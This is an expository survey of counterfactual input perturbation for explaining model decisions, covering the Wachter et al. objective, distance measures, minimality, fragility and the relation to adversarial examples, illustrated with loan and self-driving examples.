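# Counterfactual input perturbation: finding the smallest realistic change that alters a model's decision

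## The question and its basic form

A counterfactual perturbation is an edit to a machine-learning model's input that changes the model's decision. Researchers search for such edits to learn what would have had to be different for the model to decide otherwise in a particular case. When the edit is small and the edited input could exist, the edit shows which parts of the input the decision depended on. The standard examples are judgements about people, such as credit scores, but the same question applies to learned controllers, which choose a series of actions to steer a car or play a game.

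Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, imagine a lender refusing a loan to an applicant with an annual income of £30,000. Their explanation is that the applicant would have got the loan with an income of £45,000. This tells the applicant which number led to the refusal and how much higher it would have had to be, without revealing the scoring formula.

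Suppose driving software slows a car although nobody is crossing the road. A pedestrian is standing at the kerb, a van is opposite, and the road is wet. An engineer can rebuild the scene in a simulator, move the pedestrian two metres back, change nothing else and rerun the software. If the car now holds its speed, the braking depended on where the pedestrian stood. If it still brakes, she can try changing the van or the wet road.

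A *model* $f$ is a function, usually learned from data, that maps an input to an output. Its *decision* is that output or a result derived from it, such as a loan approval when an applicant's score passes a threshold. A *feature* is any part of the input that someone can change, such as an income, a word, a pixel, or a pedestrian. The *factual input* $x$ is the input the model received, and a *counterfactual input* $x'$ is an edited version of $x$ that changes the decision. For a controller, the input is a *state* $s$, which describes the situation at one moment, and the decision is an *action* $a$, such as braking. The function that maps states to actions is the *policy* $\pi$.

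Access to a model's predictions is enough to ask what smallest realistic change to an input would alter the model's decision, although some methods of searching for that change need more access. Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2020) make this point in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning*, a review of 39 papers.

### From the closest possible world to the closest input

Philosophers call a sentence of the form "if A had been the case, C would have been the case" a counterfactual conditional. In *Causation*, Lewis (1973) defined when such sentences are true using possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might have been. The conditional is true when some world with both A and C is more similar overall to the actual world than any world with A but not C. One of his examples, which the early AI memo *Cartesian Counterfactuals* (1980) took up, is that kangaroos without tails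 would topple over. To evaluate it, we consider a world as much like ours as the missing tails permit and ask whether the kangaroos there topple over.

Lewis allows ties in this ranking, and a refused applicant may likewise have two equally small routes to approval. He also does not assume that a closest world exists, since there may be an endless series of closer and closer ones. Similarly, if a lender approves every income strictly above £45,000, there is no smallest sufficient income, and a program has to use an amount such as a pound or a penny above the threshold. Lewis does not specify how to weigh one respect of similarity against another. Kment makes that weighting his main question in *Counterfactuals and Explanation*, and the same question arises in machine learning when choosing a distance measure.

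Wachter and colleagues applied the idea to model inputs instead of possible worlds. They define an explanation as a statement that the model returned a score because certain variables had certain values, and that it would have returned a different score if those variables had taken other values and all the rest had stayed the same. Ideally, the new values differ as little as possible from the original ones. Such an explanation describes only the model. They compare it to explaining that someone trusts a person for being a Capricorn, which can be true of her trust whether or not Capricorns are trustworthy. Similarly, a higher income may change the lender's decision whether or not it makes anyone more likely to repay.

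They say this procedure resembles Judea Pearl's work more than Lewis's. Pearl writes each variable as a function of its causes and then sets a chosen variable directly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, this structural equations framework now also dominates the philosophical debate about causation.

Verma and colleagues credit the 2017 paper by Wachter and colleagues with first proposing counterfactual explanations. That is fair for the general form, but Wachter and colleagues themselves point to earlier work by Martens and Provost, who removed words from web pages until a classifier stopped labelling the pages "adult". That technique does not extend easily to numerical features, or even to adding words.

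### The objective

Training a model means adjusting its internal weights $w$ until its outputs fit the data. Wachter and colleagues hold the weights fixed and adjust the input instead:

$$\arg\min_{x'}\ \max_{\lambda}\ \lambda\,\big(f_w(x') - y'\big)^2 + d(x, x')$$

The target $y'$ is the output the searcher wants, for instance the score at which the lender approves. The squared term measures how far the model's output for the edited input is from that target, and the distance $d(x, x')$ measures how far the edited input is from the factual one. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight on missing the target. As $\lambda$ grows, the penalty for any given $x'$ that misses grows without limit, so only inputs that hit the target remain candidates, and minimising the distance term selects the nearest of them. Verma and colleagues write the same problem as minimising $d(x, x')$ subject to the constraint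 $f(x') = y'$.

An invented example shows why $\lambda$ has to grow. A lender's score rises linearly from 0 at an income of £30,000 to 1 at £45,000, and the lender approves applicants who score at least 0.99. The applicant earns £30,000, the target score is 1, and distance is the square of the income change, measured in units of £15,000. With $\lambda = 1$, the best input is £37,500, where the score is only 0.5. With $\lambda = 9$ it is £43,500, and with $\lambda = 99$ it is £44,850, which is just enough for approval. In practice, the search solves for $x'$, raises $\lambda$, and repeats until the output is close enough to the target. In an experiment on diabetes data, Wachter and colleagues looked for changes that would give each patient a risk score of 0.5, and the results they published score 0.51.

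Later papers change the terms of the objective. *Counterfactual Explanation Policies in RL* (Deshmukh et al., 2023) replaces the squared term with cross-entropy, a standard measure of classification error. *ACE* (2025) penalises the score's distance from 0.5, the boundary between two classes, and adds terms for the number or size of the changes and for distance from the training data.

For a controller, $x$ is the state and $f$ is the policy. A self-driving car can choose among more than two actions, so the question must specify which new decision the change should produce. The nearest scene in which the car holds its speed may differ from the nearest scene in which it swerves. *Generating Counterfactual Explanations Under Temporal Constraints* (2025) uses a looser definition that accepts any decision other than the original.

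### Four requirements

Validity means that the model gives the different decision on the edited input. Changing the income to £37,500 is not valid because, although the edit goes in the right direction, the model still refuses. For a set of edits, validity is the share that change the decision, as in *Fair Recourse for All* (2026).

Proximity is how close the edited input is to the factual input under a stated distance measure. Verma and colleagues describe an applicant, Alice, who needs $10,000 more income to get a mortgage. An edit that adds $50,000 is also valid, but it fails on proximity and would badly mislead her about how close she came to approval.

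Sparsity concerns how few features the edit changes. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade-point average (GPA) and the score on the LSAT, the entrance exam, then asked what would bring each student to the average prediction. For one student, a search using a squared distance changed both the GPA, from 3.1 to 3.0, and the LSAT score, from 39.0 to 34.0. A search using a distance that adds up absolute changes reached the target with the LSAT change alone. Readers have to check whether a lower or higher figure means a sparser edit. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) counts the changed features and *CEL* (2026), a benchmark for these methods, uses the fraction changed, so lower is sparser in both, but higher is sparser when a paper reports the share left unchanged. Proximity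 does not guarantee sparsity. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) observes that some methods minimise the set of changed features, while others allow broader changes as long as the overall shift stays small.

An edited input is coherent if it could exist. The law-school data code race as 0 or 1, but the first search returned values such as 0.3 and −1.0. When Wachter and colleagues forced race to be 0 or 1, the same distance measure gave one student a GPA of −1.6. Such errors are easier to catch than a combination of values that are each possible alone but impossible together. Verma and colleagues give the example of an applicant who gains a university degree without getting any older. The statistical part of coherence, which the literature calls plausibility, is how likely the edited input is under the distribution of the data. *CEL* estimates it with a separate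 model of that distribution.

This is in tension with the original definition, in which all other variables stay constant. Wachter and colleagues knew that this treats features as independent. They reply that someone auditing a credit file is looking for wrong entries, which can sensibly be treated as independent, and that accurate causal models are hard to build and explain. This defence is reasonable for data errors but not for a street scene, where moving a pedestrian without his shadow produces an image that no camera would record. Without coherence, the objective also admits adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so slightly that their meaning stays the same although the output changes. Wachter and colleagues accept this point for images, and hold that whether a counterfactual comes from a possible world matters at least as much as how close it is to the original input.

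### Saliency maps, counterfactual outcomes and counterfactual policies

A saliency map shades an input, most often an image, by how much each part mattered to the decision. Deshmukh and colleagues cite saliency work on agents that play Atari games from the raw screen. For the braking car, the map might highlight the pedestrian, but the engineer could not tell from it whether the car would have held its speed with the pedestrian two metres further back. The method scores the features of one scene and doesn't produce a second scene to test. Simple local approximations of a model, another common way to rank features, have a further weakness. Wachter and colleagues found that these approximations can give widely varying estimates of a variable's importance even when the model has only one variable.

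Researchers who study counterfactual outcomes ask what would have happened after a different action. In *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez (2021) consider a physician whose patient does not improve. They look for a sequence of treatments that differs from the real one in at most $k$ actions and could have led to a better result. For the car, the matching question is whether it would have hit the pedestrian if it had not braked.

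Such an answer needs a different kind of evidence. Anyone who can run a model can test an edited input and see the decision, but nobody can return a patient to an earlier state and try a different treatment. Tsirtsis and colleagues therefore infer the patient's response from a causal model of the environment. Several such models can give identical probabilities of moving from one state to the next but different answers about what would have happened in a particular case, so the researchers have to restrict themselves to one class of models by assumption. Input perturbation needs no such assumption to establish that the decision changed, though it may need a good simulator to make the edited scene coherent.

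A counterfactual policy is a changed version of the controller itself. COUNTERPOL, the method of Deshmukh and colleagues, starts from a trained policy $\pi_0$ and searches for the least change that would bring its performance up or down to a chosen level:

$$\arg\min_{\pi}\ \lVert J_\pi - R_{\text{target}} \rVert_p + k\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi)$$

$J_\pi$ is the total reward that the policy can expect to collect, $R_{\text{target}}$ is the desired total, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the new policy's action probabilities depart from the old ones. The coefficient $k$ sets how heavily the objective penalizes that departure. Like the objective of Wachter and colleagues, this one combines a target term with a distance term, but COUNTERPOL searches over policies. For a driving model, it would change how the model drives on the same streets, whereas input perturbation would keep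 the model fixed and change the street.

### Explaining a decision and advising a person

Wachter and colleagues want their explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, and learn what to change to get a better one next time. Unlike the first two aims, which concern a decision already made, the third also requires that the person be able to make the change. Verma and colleagues remark that telling Alice to become ten years younger would be of little use to her. This requirement is usually called actionability, which *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, describes as introducing only feasible or allowed changes. In *Fair Recourse for All*, the users themselves specify which features they are willing to change. Advice also holds only if the lender still uses the same model when the applicant returns.

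The law-school experiment shows how far a counterfactual's value as advice can differ from its value as an explanation. For two students recorded as black in the data, the smallest edit that produced an average prediction raised the LSAT score and changed the race to white. This edit is useless as advice, but it is the search's most important finding as an explanation because it shows that the network's treatment of these students depended on race. A search limited to features that a student can change would have missed it. Wachter and colleagues warn, however, that an edit that leaves race unchanged is no evidence that race was irrelevant.

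A valid and coherent edit establishes that the decision depended on the features it changed. This is part of any answer to "why", even though it leaves the model's internal workings unexplained. Some of the literature understates this by describing the method as if its only purpose were to give advice. Verma and colleagues, for example, write that counterfactual explanations do not explicitly answer the "why" part of a decision and offer suggestions instead.

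The Court of Justice of the European Union also emphasised understanding in *Automated credit assessment* (2025). A mobile operator in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the explanation must enable the customer to understand and challenge the decision, and suggested that it could be appropriate to state how far a variation in the personal data would have led to a different result.

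A counterfactual for a controller, such as one that drives a car, usually doesn't need to advise anyone on how to get a different decision. The engineer can therefore change anything in the scene that could have been different, including the weather and the positions of other people, whether or not anyone could have changed it.

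## What makes a change minimal

An engineer who can change anything in a street scene still needs a rule for deciding which of two changes is smaller. For example, she might compare moving the pedestrian two metres, which is one large change, with drying the road and shifting the van half a metre, which are two slight ones. Researchers have several rules for comparing such edits, and these can give different answers for the same model and input.

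### Counting features and measuring distance

The simplest rule, L0, counts the features whose values differ between the factual input $x$ and the edited input $x'$. L1 adds up the sizes of the changes, and L2 is the straight-line distance between the two inputs:

$$\lVert x'-x\rVert_1=\sum_i |x'_i-x_i| \qquad\qquad \lVert x'-x\rVert_2=\sqrt{\sum_i (x'_i-x_i)^2}$$

L0 ignores how far a feature moves, so raising income by £1 and raising it by £100,000 both count as one change. In *On the Robustness of Sparse Counterfactual Explanations to Adverse Perturbations*, Virgolin and Fracaros (2022) prefer L1 as a measure of effort. They argue that if features are independent, the effort of changing several is the sum of the separate efforts, and each effort plausibly grows in proportion to the change. They also add an L0 term with a weight $\lambda$, because a person can work on only a few things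 at once.

L1 and L2 add amounts across features, which makes sense only if the units are comparable, and a pound of income is not comparable to a year of employment. A common remedy, which Wachter and colleagues used and which Wang, Qian and colleagues (2023), in *Flexible and Robust Counterfactual Explanations with Minimal Satisfiable Perturbations*, list among the usual cost functions, is to divide each change by the feature's median absolute deviation (MAD):

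$$d(x,x')=\sum_i \frac{|x'_i-x_i|}{\mathrm{MAD}_i} \qquad\qquad \mathrm{MAD}_i=\operatorname{median}_j\big|X_{ji}-\operatorname{median}_l X_{li}\big|$$

Here $X_{ji}$ is the value of feature $i$ for person $j$ in the data. If five applicants earn £20,000, £25,000, £30,000, £35,000 and £90,000, the median is £30,000 and the distances from it are £10,000, £5,000, £0, £5,000 and £60,000. The median of those distances, the MAD, is £5,000, so a rise of £15,000 counts as 3 units. Dividing by the standard deviation instead would make it less than 0.6, because the one high earner raises the standard deviation above £25,000. But if more than half the people have the same value for a feature, as often happens with yes-or-no features, the MAD is zero and the formula divides by zero.

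Gower distance handles data that mix numbers with categories. Virgolin and Fracaros use this version, where $n$ is the number of features and the square bracket equals 1 if the category changed and 0 if it did not:

$$\gamma(x,x')=\frac{1}{n}\Big(\sum_{i\ \text{numerical}}\frac{|x'_i-x_i|}{\max_i-\min_i}+\sum_{j\ \text{categorical}}[x'_j\neq x_j]\Big)$$

The result always lies between 0 and 1. Suppose a lender records only an applicant's income, which can range from £0 to £150,000, and housing status. A rise of £15,000 counts as 0.05, while a move from tenant to owner counts as 0.5. Any change of category counts as much as moving a number across its whole range, which may not match people's sense of how big the change is. If a researcher takes the range from the data, one very high income can widen it so much that everyone else's pay rises count for very little.

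### Three smallest changes to one score

Suppose a model computes the score $3a+2b+c$ and changes its decision when the score reaches 6. The factual input is $(0,0,0)$, and $a$ cannot exceed 1.

Under L0, changing $a$ alone is not enough, since $a$ can add at most 3. Changing only $b$ by 3 is enough, and so is changing only $c$ by 6. Both edits change one feature, so they tie under L0, and choosing the smaller one gives $(0,3,0)$.

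The L1 distance is smallest when the change goes to the features that add most to the score per unit. A unit of $a$ adds 3, so $a$ goes up to its limit of 1. The next most effective feature is $b$, which has to rise by 1.5 to add the remaining 3 points. The answer is $(1,1.5,0)$.

L2 squares each change, so one large change counts for more than the same total spread over several features. If $a$ had no limit, the smallest edit would change the features in proportion to their weights, giving $(9/7,\,6/7,\,3/7)$. With $a$ capped at 1, the other 3 points come from changing $b$ and $c$ in the ratio 2 to 1, which gives $(1,1.2,0.6)$.

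| Edited input | Features changed (L0) | Total change (L1) | Straight-line distance (L2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 3, 0) | **1** | 3.0 | 3.00 |
| (1, 1.5, 0) | 2 | **2.5** | 1.80 |
| (1, 1.2, 0.6) | 3 | 2.8 | **1.67** |

All three edits are valid, and each is the smallest by one measure. Someone who saw only the top row might conclude that the decision depended on $b$, while someone who saw only the bottom row might conclude that it depended on every feature. Wachter and colleagues found the same kind of difference between L1 and squared L2 in their law-school search.

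Small choices also change which edit is minimal. With no limit on $a$, $(2,0,0)$ would be minimal under both L0 and L1. Under the combined measure of Virgolin and Fracaros, $(0,3,0)$ scores $3+\lambda$ and $(1,1.5,0)$ scores $2.5+2\lambda$, so the one-feature edit is smaller once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.5. If the MAD is 1 for $a$ and $b$ but 4 for $c$, the smallest edit by MAD-weighted L1 is $(0,0,6)$, with a score of 1.5.

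*A Generalized-Bayes Perspective on Counterfactual Explanations* (Kinjo, 2026) interprets the choice of distance probabilistically. Each candidate edit $x'$ starts with a weight of $e^{-d(x,x')}$, which is reduced if its prediction misses the target. The candidate with the highest final weight minimises the usual sum of target error and distance. Choosing L1 amounts to starting from a Laplace distribution around the factual input, and choosing squared L2 amounts to starting from a normal distribution. Kinjo states that the user supplies this starting distribution and that it does not describe how the data arose. The equivalence therefore makes the assumption behind each distance explicit but gives no basis for deciding which distance is right.

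### Smallest sets and irreducible sets

Sometimes the engineer only wants to know which features to change, regardless of how far each one moves. Suppose the car holds its speed if she moves the pedestrian back, or if she both removes the van and dries the road, but neither of those last two changes is enough alone. The set {van, road} is *irreducible*, because it has no unnecessary member. It is not a *smallest* set, because {pedestrian} also works and has only one member. A smallest set is always irreducible, since dropping an unnecessary member would leave a smaller set that still worked.

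*Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* defines both ideas formally. A set is irreducible if no proper subset of its features can change the decision, whatever values they take. In the worked example, the L1 answer changes $a$ and $b$, but {a, b} is reducible because a larger change to $b$ alone would also change the decision. The only irreducible sets are {b} and {c}. The feature with the largest weight in the score belongs to neither, so a list of irreducible sets is a poor guide to how heavily a model weighs each feature.

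Wang and colleagues argue for irreducible sets of changes over the smallest sets because counting features treats all features as interchangeable. An applicant might get a loan with a better degree and a better credit score, or with a higher salary. Raising the salary changes fewer features, but it is not necessarily the smaller change, so their method returns both options. The method is built for data such as medical tests, where each feature has a normal range. It moves an abnormal value to the nearest end of that range (a body mass index of 40 becomes 24.9) and looks for every irreducible set of such replacements.

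### What one method can guarantee

A minimal edit changes the decision on one input. People may want a stronger statement, for example that a certain value would change the decision wherever it occurred. *Axiomatic Foundations* treats an *explainer* as a function that takes a model and an input and returns sets of feature values. It states nine properties, or axioms, that an explainer might have and proves which of them are compatible.

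The paper's running example is a model that predicts where to take a friend, given the temperature and her favourite activity. The model outputs "beach" on hot days, "mountain" if the day is mild and she likes climbing or if it is freezing and she likes skiing, and "cinema" otherwise. If it is freezing and she likes reading, the output is "cinema", and replacing reading with skiing changes it to "mountain". This explanation satisfies Novelty, because it uses only values that the input lacked, and Weak Validity, because it changes the decision for this input. It fails Strong Validity, which requires that no input with the new value gets the original decision, because the model still outputs "cinema" on a mild day for a friend who likes skiing. Replacing "freezing" with "hot" satisfies Strong Validity, since the model outputs "beach" on every hot day.

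The paper proves that seven combinations of axioms are impossible to satisfy together. All seven include Success, the requirement to return at least one explanation for every input. An explainer that never returned an explanation would satisfy the other eight axioms, so those axioms conflict only when Success is also required.

One impossible combination is Success, Novelty and Strong Validity. Suppose a model has two yes-or-no features and makes one of three decisions, depending on whether the input has zero, one or two yeses. If the input is (no, yes), changing the first feature to yes gives (yes, yes) and a different decision. But (yes, no) also has yes as its first value, and it gets the original decision. Every other set of new values fails too, because (yes, no) contains it.

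An explanation can instead name values that the input already has, as in "had it not been hot, the decision would not have been the beach". The paper calls this a necessary reason. Feasibility requires the explanation to use only the input's own values, and Sceptical Validity requires the decision to change whenever all the values in the explanation are replaced, whatever the replacements are. Success is incompatible with these two requirements together. On the freezing day with the friend who reads, the decision stays "cinema" if the day becomes mild, if the friend climbs instead, or if the day becomes mild and the friend skis instead.

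The other five impossibilities are:

- Success, Feasibility and Weak Validity, because putting an input's own values back into it changes nothing.
- Success, Feasibility, Novelty and Non-Triviality (the ban on empty explanations), because no value is both old and new.
- Success, Non-Triviality and Coreness, which admits only values shared by every input with the same decision. The two inputs that lead to the mountain share none.
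- Success, Non-Triviality and Equivalence (the same explanations for all inputs with the same decision), together with Feasibility.
- The same three together with Novelty.

The paper derives five kinds of explanation from these axioms, two about how a model treats a whole class and three about a single input. Nearly all existing methods, including all those that minimise L0, L1 or any other distance, produce the same kind, which the paper calls credulous sufficient reasons and defines by Novelty and Weak Validity. Switching to another distance therefore changes which edit the method returns, but the result still shows only that this edit changes the decision on this input.

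### The cost of finding the smallest set

Finding a smallest set can take a lot of computing. *Axiomatic Foundations* analyses models that are known logical formulas over $n$ yes-or-no features. For these models, finding any counterfactual input is NP-hard, and so is finding a smallest set, which means that no known method runs in manageable time in every case as $n$ grows. Even checking that a proposed set is smallest is co-NP-complete. One smaller set that works disproves the claim, but confirming it requires ruling out every smaller set, and 20 features have more than a million subsets.

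Finding an irreducible set takes at most $n$ calls to a satisfiability solver, a program that decides whether any assignment of values makes a formula true. One method starts with every feature free to vary, then fixes each in turn at its original value and checks whether the decision can still change. If it can, the feature stays fixed; otherwise the method frees it again. The features still free at the end form an irreducible set. The paper gives no such bound for finding a smallest set.

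Most learned models are not short formulas, so Wang and colleagues test each set of features by running the model. Their program starts with a set whose changes alter the decision, then removes one feature at a time as long as the decision stays changed. They assume that bringing another abnormal value into its normal range never makes the favourable prediction less likely. Without this assumption, the search can miss a smaller set. For example, if changing A, B and C together alters the decision, and changing A alone does too, but changing any two does not, the search stops at all three because removing any one of them restores the original decision.

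*Axiomatic Foundations* notes that some of these problems take only polynomial time for decision trees and monotonic functions. For the rest, researchers mostly rely on heuristic searches. Virgolin and Fracaros compared five of them and point out that none guarantees the smallest edit. In a few of their experiments, a search with an extra requirement found a smaller edit than the search without it, so the search without it must have missed the minimum. In most experimental papers, then, a "minimal" change is the smallest one the search found.

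### Several equally small changes

Even with a perfect search, several edits can tie for the smallest. Suppose a model's score is $a+b$, the threshold is 1 and the starting point is $(0,0)$. Under L1, the edits $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and every mixture of them, such as $(0.3,0.7)$, reach the threshold with the same total change of 1. L2 has a single smallest edit, $(0.5,0.5)$, but only because it favors spreading the change over both features. A program that prints only $(1,0)$ would mislead readers into thinking that $a$ alone was the reason for the decision, although the model treats $a$ and $b$ identically.

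There can be many irreducible sets. Wang and colleagues show that the number is largest when changing any half of the abnormal features is enough to alter the decision and changing fewer is not. In that case, 10 abnormal features give 252 irreducible sets, and 20 give 184,756. Real data can produce far fewer. On a set of thyroid records with four features, their method found only one explanation per patient, though it fixes each feature's new value in advance and so has fewer possible changes to consider than most methods.

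Ties and near-ties also make explanations unstable. Wang and colleagues describe two applicants with similar finances. One is told she needs a slightly higher salary, while the other is told he needs a further degree and a better job. They trace such differences to noise in the input, retraining of the model, and the search's random choices and settings. To test their own method, they retrained networks from different starting weights and added random noise to inputs, then measured how far apart the two sets of edits were. They report that its edits were more consistent than those of the methods they compared it with. Part of that consistency comes from the normal ranges, whose endpoints do not change when the model does.

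Averaging several good candidate edits can produce one that misses the target. In a simulation with two features, Kinjo sampled many edits that brought a predicted number close to a target. These edits lay along a curved region with more than one cluster, and their average fell between the clusters, where the prediction was far from the target. The average had a squared error of 3.65, compared with 0.01 for the edit that a direct search found.

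Kinjo also averages how far each feature moves across the sampled edits, as a measure of its importance. In a simulation with ten features, the three that had no influence on the outcome still moved by 0.77 to 0.81 on average, compared with only 1.04 for the feature that moved most. Such averages mean little unless they are compared with the movement of features known to be irrelevant. It is safer to show several distinct edits side by side.

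### How the input is divided and scaled

L0 counts the features that changed, so it depends on what counts as one feature. Suppose a driving model receives a camera image in which a pedestrian covers 4,000 pixels. Moving him two metres changes those pixels and about 4,000 more where he reappears, but it changes only one position in the simulator's list of objects. Altering 50 scattered pixels would be a far smaller change by pixel count, but it wouldn't correspond to anything in the street. An engineer who wants to learn how the model responds to pedestrians therefore has to count objects, but she can't tell whether the pedestrian's position, posture or clothing mattered unless she lists those as separate features.

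The same problem arises on a smaller scale when the input is a list of objects. A simulator stores a position as two coordinates. If a pedestrian moves two metres along one axis, L0 is 1 and L1 is 2. If he moves two metres diagonally, L0 is 2 and L1 is about 2.83. Turning the map by 45 degrees swaps these figures, but L2 is 2 in every case. Many data sets also store a category such as job type as several yes-or-no columns, so one change of job alters two columns.

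The smallest change also depends on the units. In the worked example, suppose someone records $b$ in tenths, so that each new unit adds only 0.2 to the score. The model's decisions stay the same, but the smallest change under L1 becomes $(1,0,3)$, which no longer uses $b$ because a unit of $c$ now adds more. Dividing by the MAD or the range removes this problem, since the divisor grows tenfold along with the values. But the same applicant, facing the same model, can then have a different smallest change when the lender compares her with a different population. A claim that an edit is minimal is therefore incomplete without the list of features, the scale and the measure.

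### Fragility at the decision boundary

A minimal edit changes the input just enough to alter the decision. In the worked example, $(0,3,0)$ scores exactly 6. If noise lowers $b$ to 2.9, the score falls to 5.8 and the original decision returns.

Virgolin and Fracaros prove that this holds in general. If an edit is optimal under their measure, then any setback, meaning a move of any of the changed features part of the way back towards its original value, undoes the edit. Otherwise the resulting input would be a valid edit closer to the factual input than the optimal one, which is a contradiction. The argument requires a measure that reflects the size of each change. If the measure only counts changed features, an optimal edit may still work after a large setback, since $(0,5,0)$ also changes one feature and scores 10.

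Noise can also affect the features that the edit left unchanged. A person can always recover from a setback to a changed feature by pushing it further in the same direction, but may be unable to reverse noise in the other features. For example, a loan applicant cannot lower inflation if it rises sharply and the bank stops granting certain loans. This kind of noise is also harder to guard against, because the model's decision at one nearby point does not guarantee its decision at another. Virgolin and Fracaros therefore only sample 64 nearby points and count how many keep the new decision.

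They account for setbacks to the changed features by choosing the edit with the lowest total cost after the worst setback. In one of their illustrations, treating a patient's vitamin deficiency costs 3 and treating blood pressure costs 4. A setback could add 2.5 to the cost of the vitamin treatment but only 1 to that of the blood-pressure treatment. The totals would then be 5.5 and 5, so the blood-pressure treatment is the better choice even though it is the larger edit.

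They tested these ideas on five data sets, covering credit risk, income, house prices, factory productivity and reoffending. The models were neural networks and random forests, which combine many decision trees. For each feature, they specified how far bad luck might move it, for example 10% either way for planned savings. An ordinary search rarely found the noise-resistant edit. With random forests, the ordinary edit matched the noise-resistant one in 4% of income cases and 84% of house-price cases, counting numerical values as equal if they were within 5% of the feature's range. When the search also had to allow for noise in the unchanged features, the match rate on the income data fell to zero.

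Virgolin and Fracaros then applied random noise and calculated the total change needed to still reach the intended input. For edits that ignored noise, the total was around 5 or 10 times the planned change. In the worst case, on the income data, it was more than 100 times, which means the noise pushed the applicant off course by about a hundred times the length of the edit. Before any noise was applied, edits chosen with noise in mind were between 1 and 7 times as large as those that ignored it. On the income data, allowing for setbacks reduced the total change after noise by two orders of magnitude. The sampling method for unchanged features did less well, and on the credit data it hardly helped. All of these figures depend on noise limits that the researchers set by their own judgement and on the assumption that features vary independently.

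Kinjo found a similar tradeoff between closeness and safety on real data. The models predicted Google searches for the manga *One Piece* from two other search trends, each on a scale from 0 to 100. Edits chosen mainly for closeness moved the input by 19.3 points on average and stayed on target under random noise 49% of the time. Edits chosen to limit the damage in the worst 10% of noisy cases moved it by 29.3 points and stayed on target 76% of the time. In the two-feature simulation, the second method also made a larger edit (1.33 against 1.13), but the edit survived noise only slightly more often (46.5% against 45.5%). The predictions had to land near a target number, so moving the input further did not automatically leave more room for error, as it would if they only had to pass a threshold.

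Wang and colleagues' method can leave a margin without searching for one, because its edits end at the edge of a feature's normal range rather than at the model's decision boundary. In their synthetic data, one rule for the favourable class requires a feature to exceed 0.5, and they set the lower end of that feature's normal range at 0.55.

A fragile edit is less of a problem for an engineer explaining a decision than for an applicant who has to act on advice. If the car holds its speed when the engineer moves the pedestrian back two metres but brakes when she moves him back only 1.99, his position still made a difference. But a real camera never delivers the same image twice, and an edit that works only at one exact distance may reflect a quirk of the decision boundary more than a general response to pedestrians. The engineer can check by moving him back a little further and rerunning the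 scene with small variations, though the edit she then reports is no longer the smallest one.

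## What makes a change coherent

A search for the smallest change is especially likely to find quirks of the decision boundary when the input is an image. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph of the kerb "pedestrian", and the engineer searches for the nearest image, by straight-line distance, that gets another label. The search will probably leave the pedestrian in place and change the brightness of some pixels, each by too little for anyone to see, until the classifier outputs "lamp post". This edit is valid and minimal, but the engineer can't learn from it what in the scene the label depended on.

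DeepFool, an algorithm for attacking image classifiers, looks for the smallest change to an image that alters its class. Researchers already called such altered images adversarial examples when Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactual explanations. Wachter and colleagues describe an adversarial example as "a counterfactual by a different name".

### Adversarial examples and counterfactuals

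Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, compared the calculations behind the two. They approximated the model near the input by a linear score $f(x)=w\cdot x+b$, with the decision changing at zero. The shortest step to the boundary is then

$$\delta=-\frac{f(x)}{\lVert w\rVert_2^2}\,w$$

DeepFool takes this step. So does the search of Wachter and colleagues, if it uses squared straight-line distance and its settings make it land exactly on the boundary. In the earlier example, the decision changed when $3a+2b+c$ reached 6. The starting score is 6 below that threshold and $\lVert w\rVert_2^2$ is 14, so both methods return $(9/7,\,6/7,\,3/7)$, which was the smallest edit by straight-line distance when $a$ had no limit. Pawelczyk and colleagues derive a bound on how far apart the two answers can be when the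 settings do not match exactly. The bound is tighter for inputs that start close to the decision boundary.

If an explanation and an attack are calculated the same way, something else must distinguish them. Researchers have proposed several criteria, and the altered photograph is a convenient test case for them.

Wachter and colleagues use the distance measure to distinguish explanations from attacks. Attack methods tend to make small changes to many variables, whereas an explanation should change few. This correctly rules out the altered photograph, which differs from the original in thousands of pixels. But *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020), another version of the review by Verma and colleagues, acknowledges that some attacks change only one pixel. Such an attack is as sparse as an edit can be, but it leaves the pedestrian in the photograph.

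They also suggest that adversarial images lie slightly outside the space of real images. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, reject this because attacks also work in the physical world. Other researchers have 3D-printed a turtle that a classifier labels a rifle, and designed a sticker that makes image-recognition software output "toaster". The altered photograph is also hard to exclude on these grounds, because sensor noise could shift every pixel by as much. The camera could in principle record that image, although this exact pattern of noise would be extraordinarily unlikely.

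Pawelczyk and colleagues show that limiting the search to realistic inputs does not separate explanations from adversarial examples either. They compare C-CHVAE, a method for explanations, with a method for "natural" adversarial examples. Both use a network to compress the input into a short code, look for the smallest change to the code that alters the decision, and expand the changed code back into an input. If both use the same network and every feature may change, they solve the same problem. In the experiments, the outputs of these two methods resembled each other more than the outputs of explanation and attack methods that were not limited to realistic inputs.

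Browne and Swift hold that counterfactuals and adversarial examples are formally equivalent and differ only in whether the changed features mean anything to people. This distinction fits the photograph well, since nobody could put the pixel changes into useful words, but it fits other cases less well. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, imagines a loan applicant who gets approved by claiming two more pets than she has. She has tricked the system, even though the feature she changed is one that people understand.

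Verma and colleagues distinguish explanations from attacks by their aims. An attacker wants the change to go unnoticed, while an explanation should make it obvious. Freiesleben objects that a definition should not depend on the user's intentions. Otherwise, the same altered photograph would be an explanation if an engineer found it and an attack if a vandal did.

Freiesleben himself proposes using the true label to distinguish adversarial examples from counterfactuals. An adversarial example must be misclassified, while a counterfactual may be classified correctly or incorrectly. He imagines a classifier that is always correct. A search starting from an image of a 3 would still find a nearby image that the classifier labels as a 9, but that image would really show a 9. This classifier would have counterfactuals but no adversarial examples, so the two cannot be the same thing.

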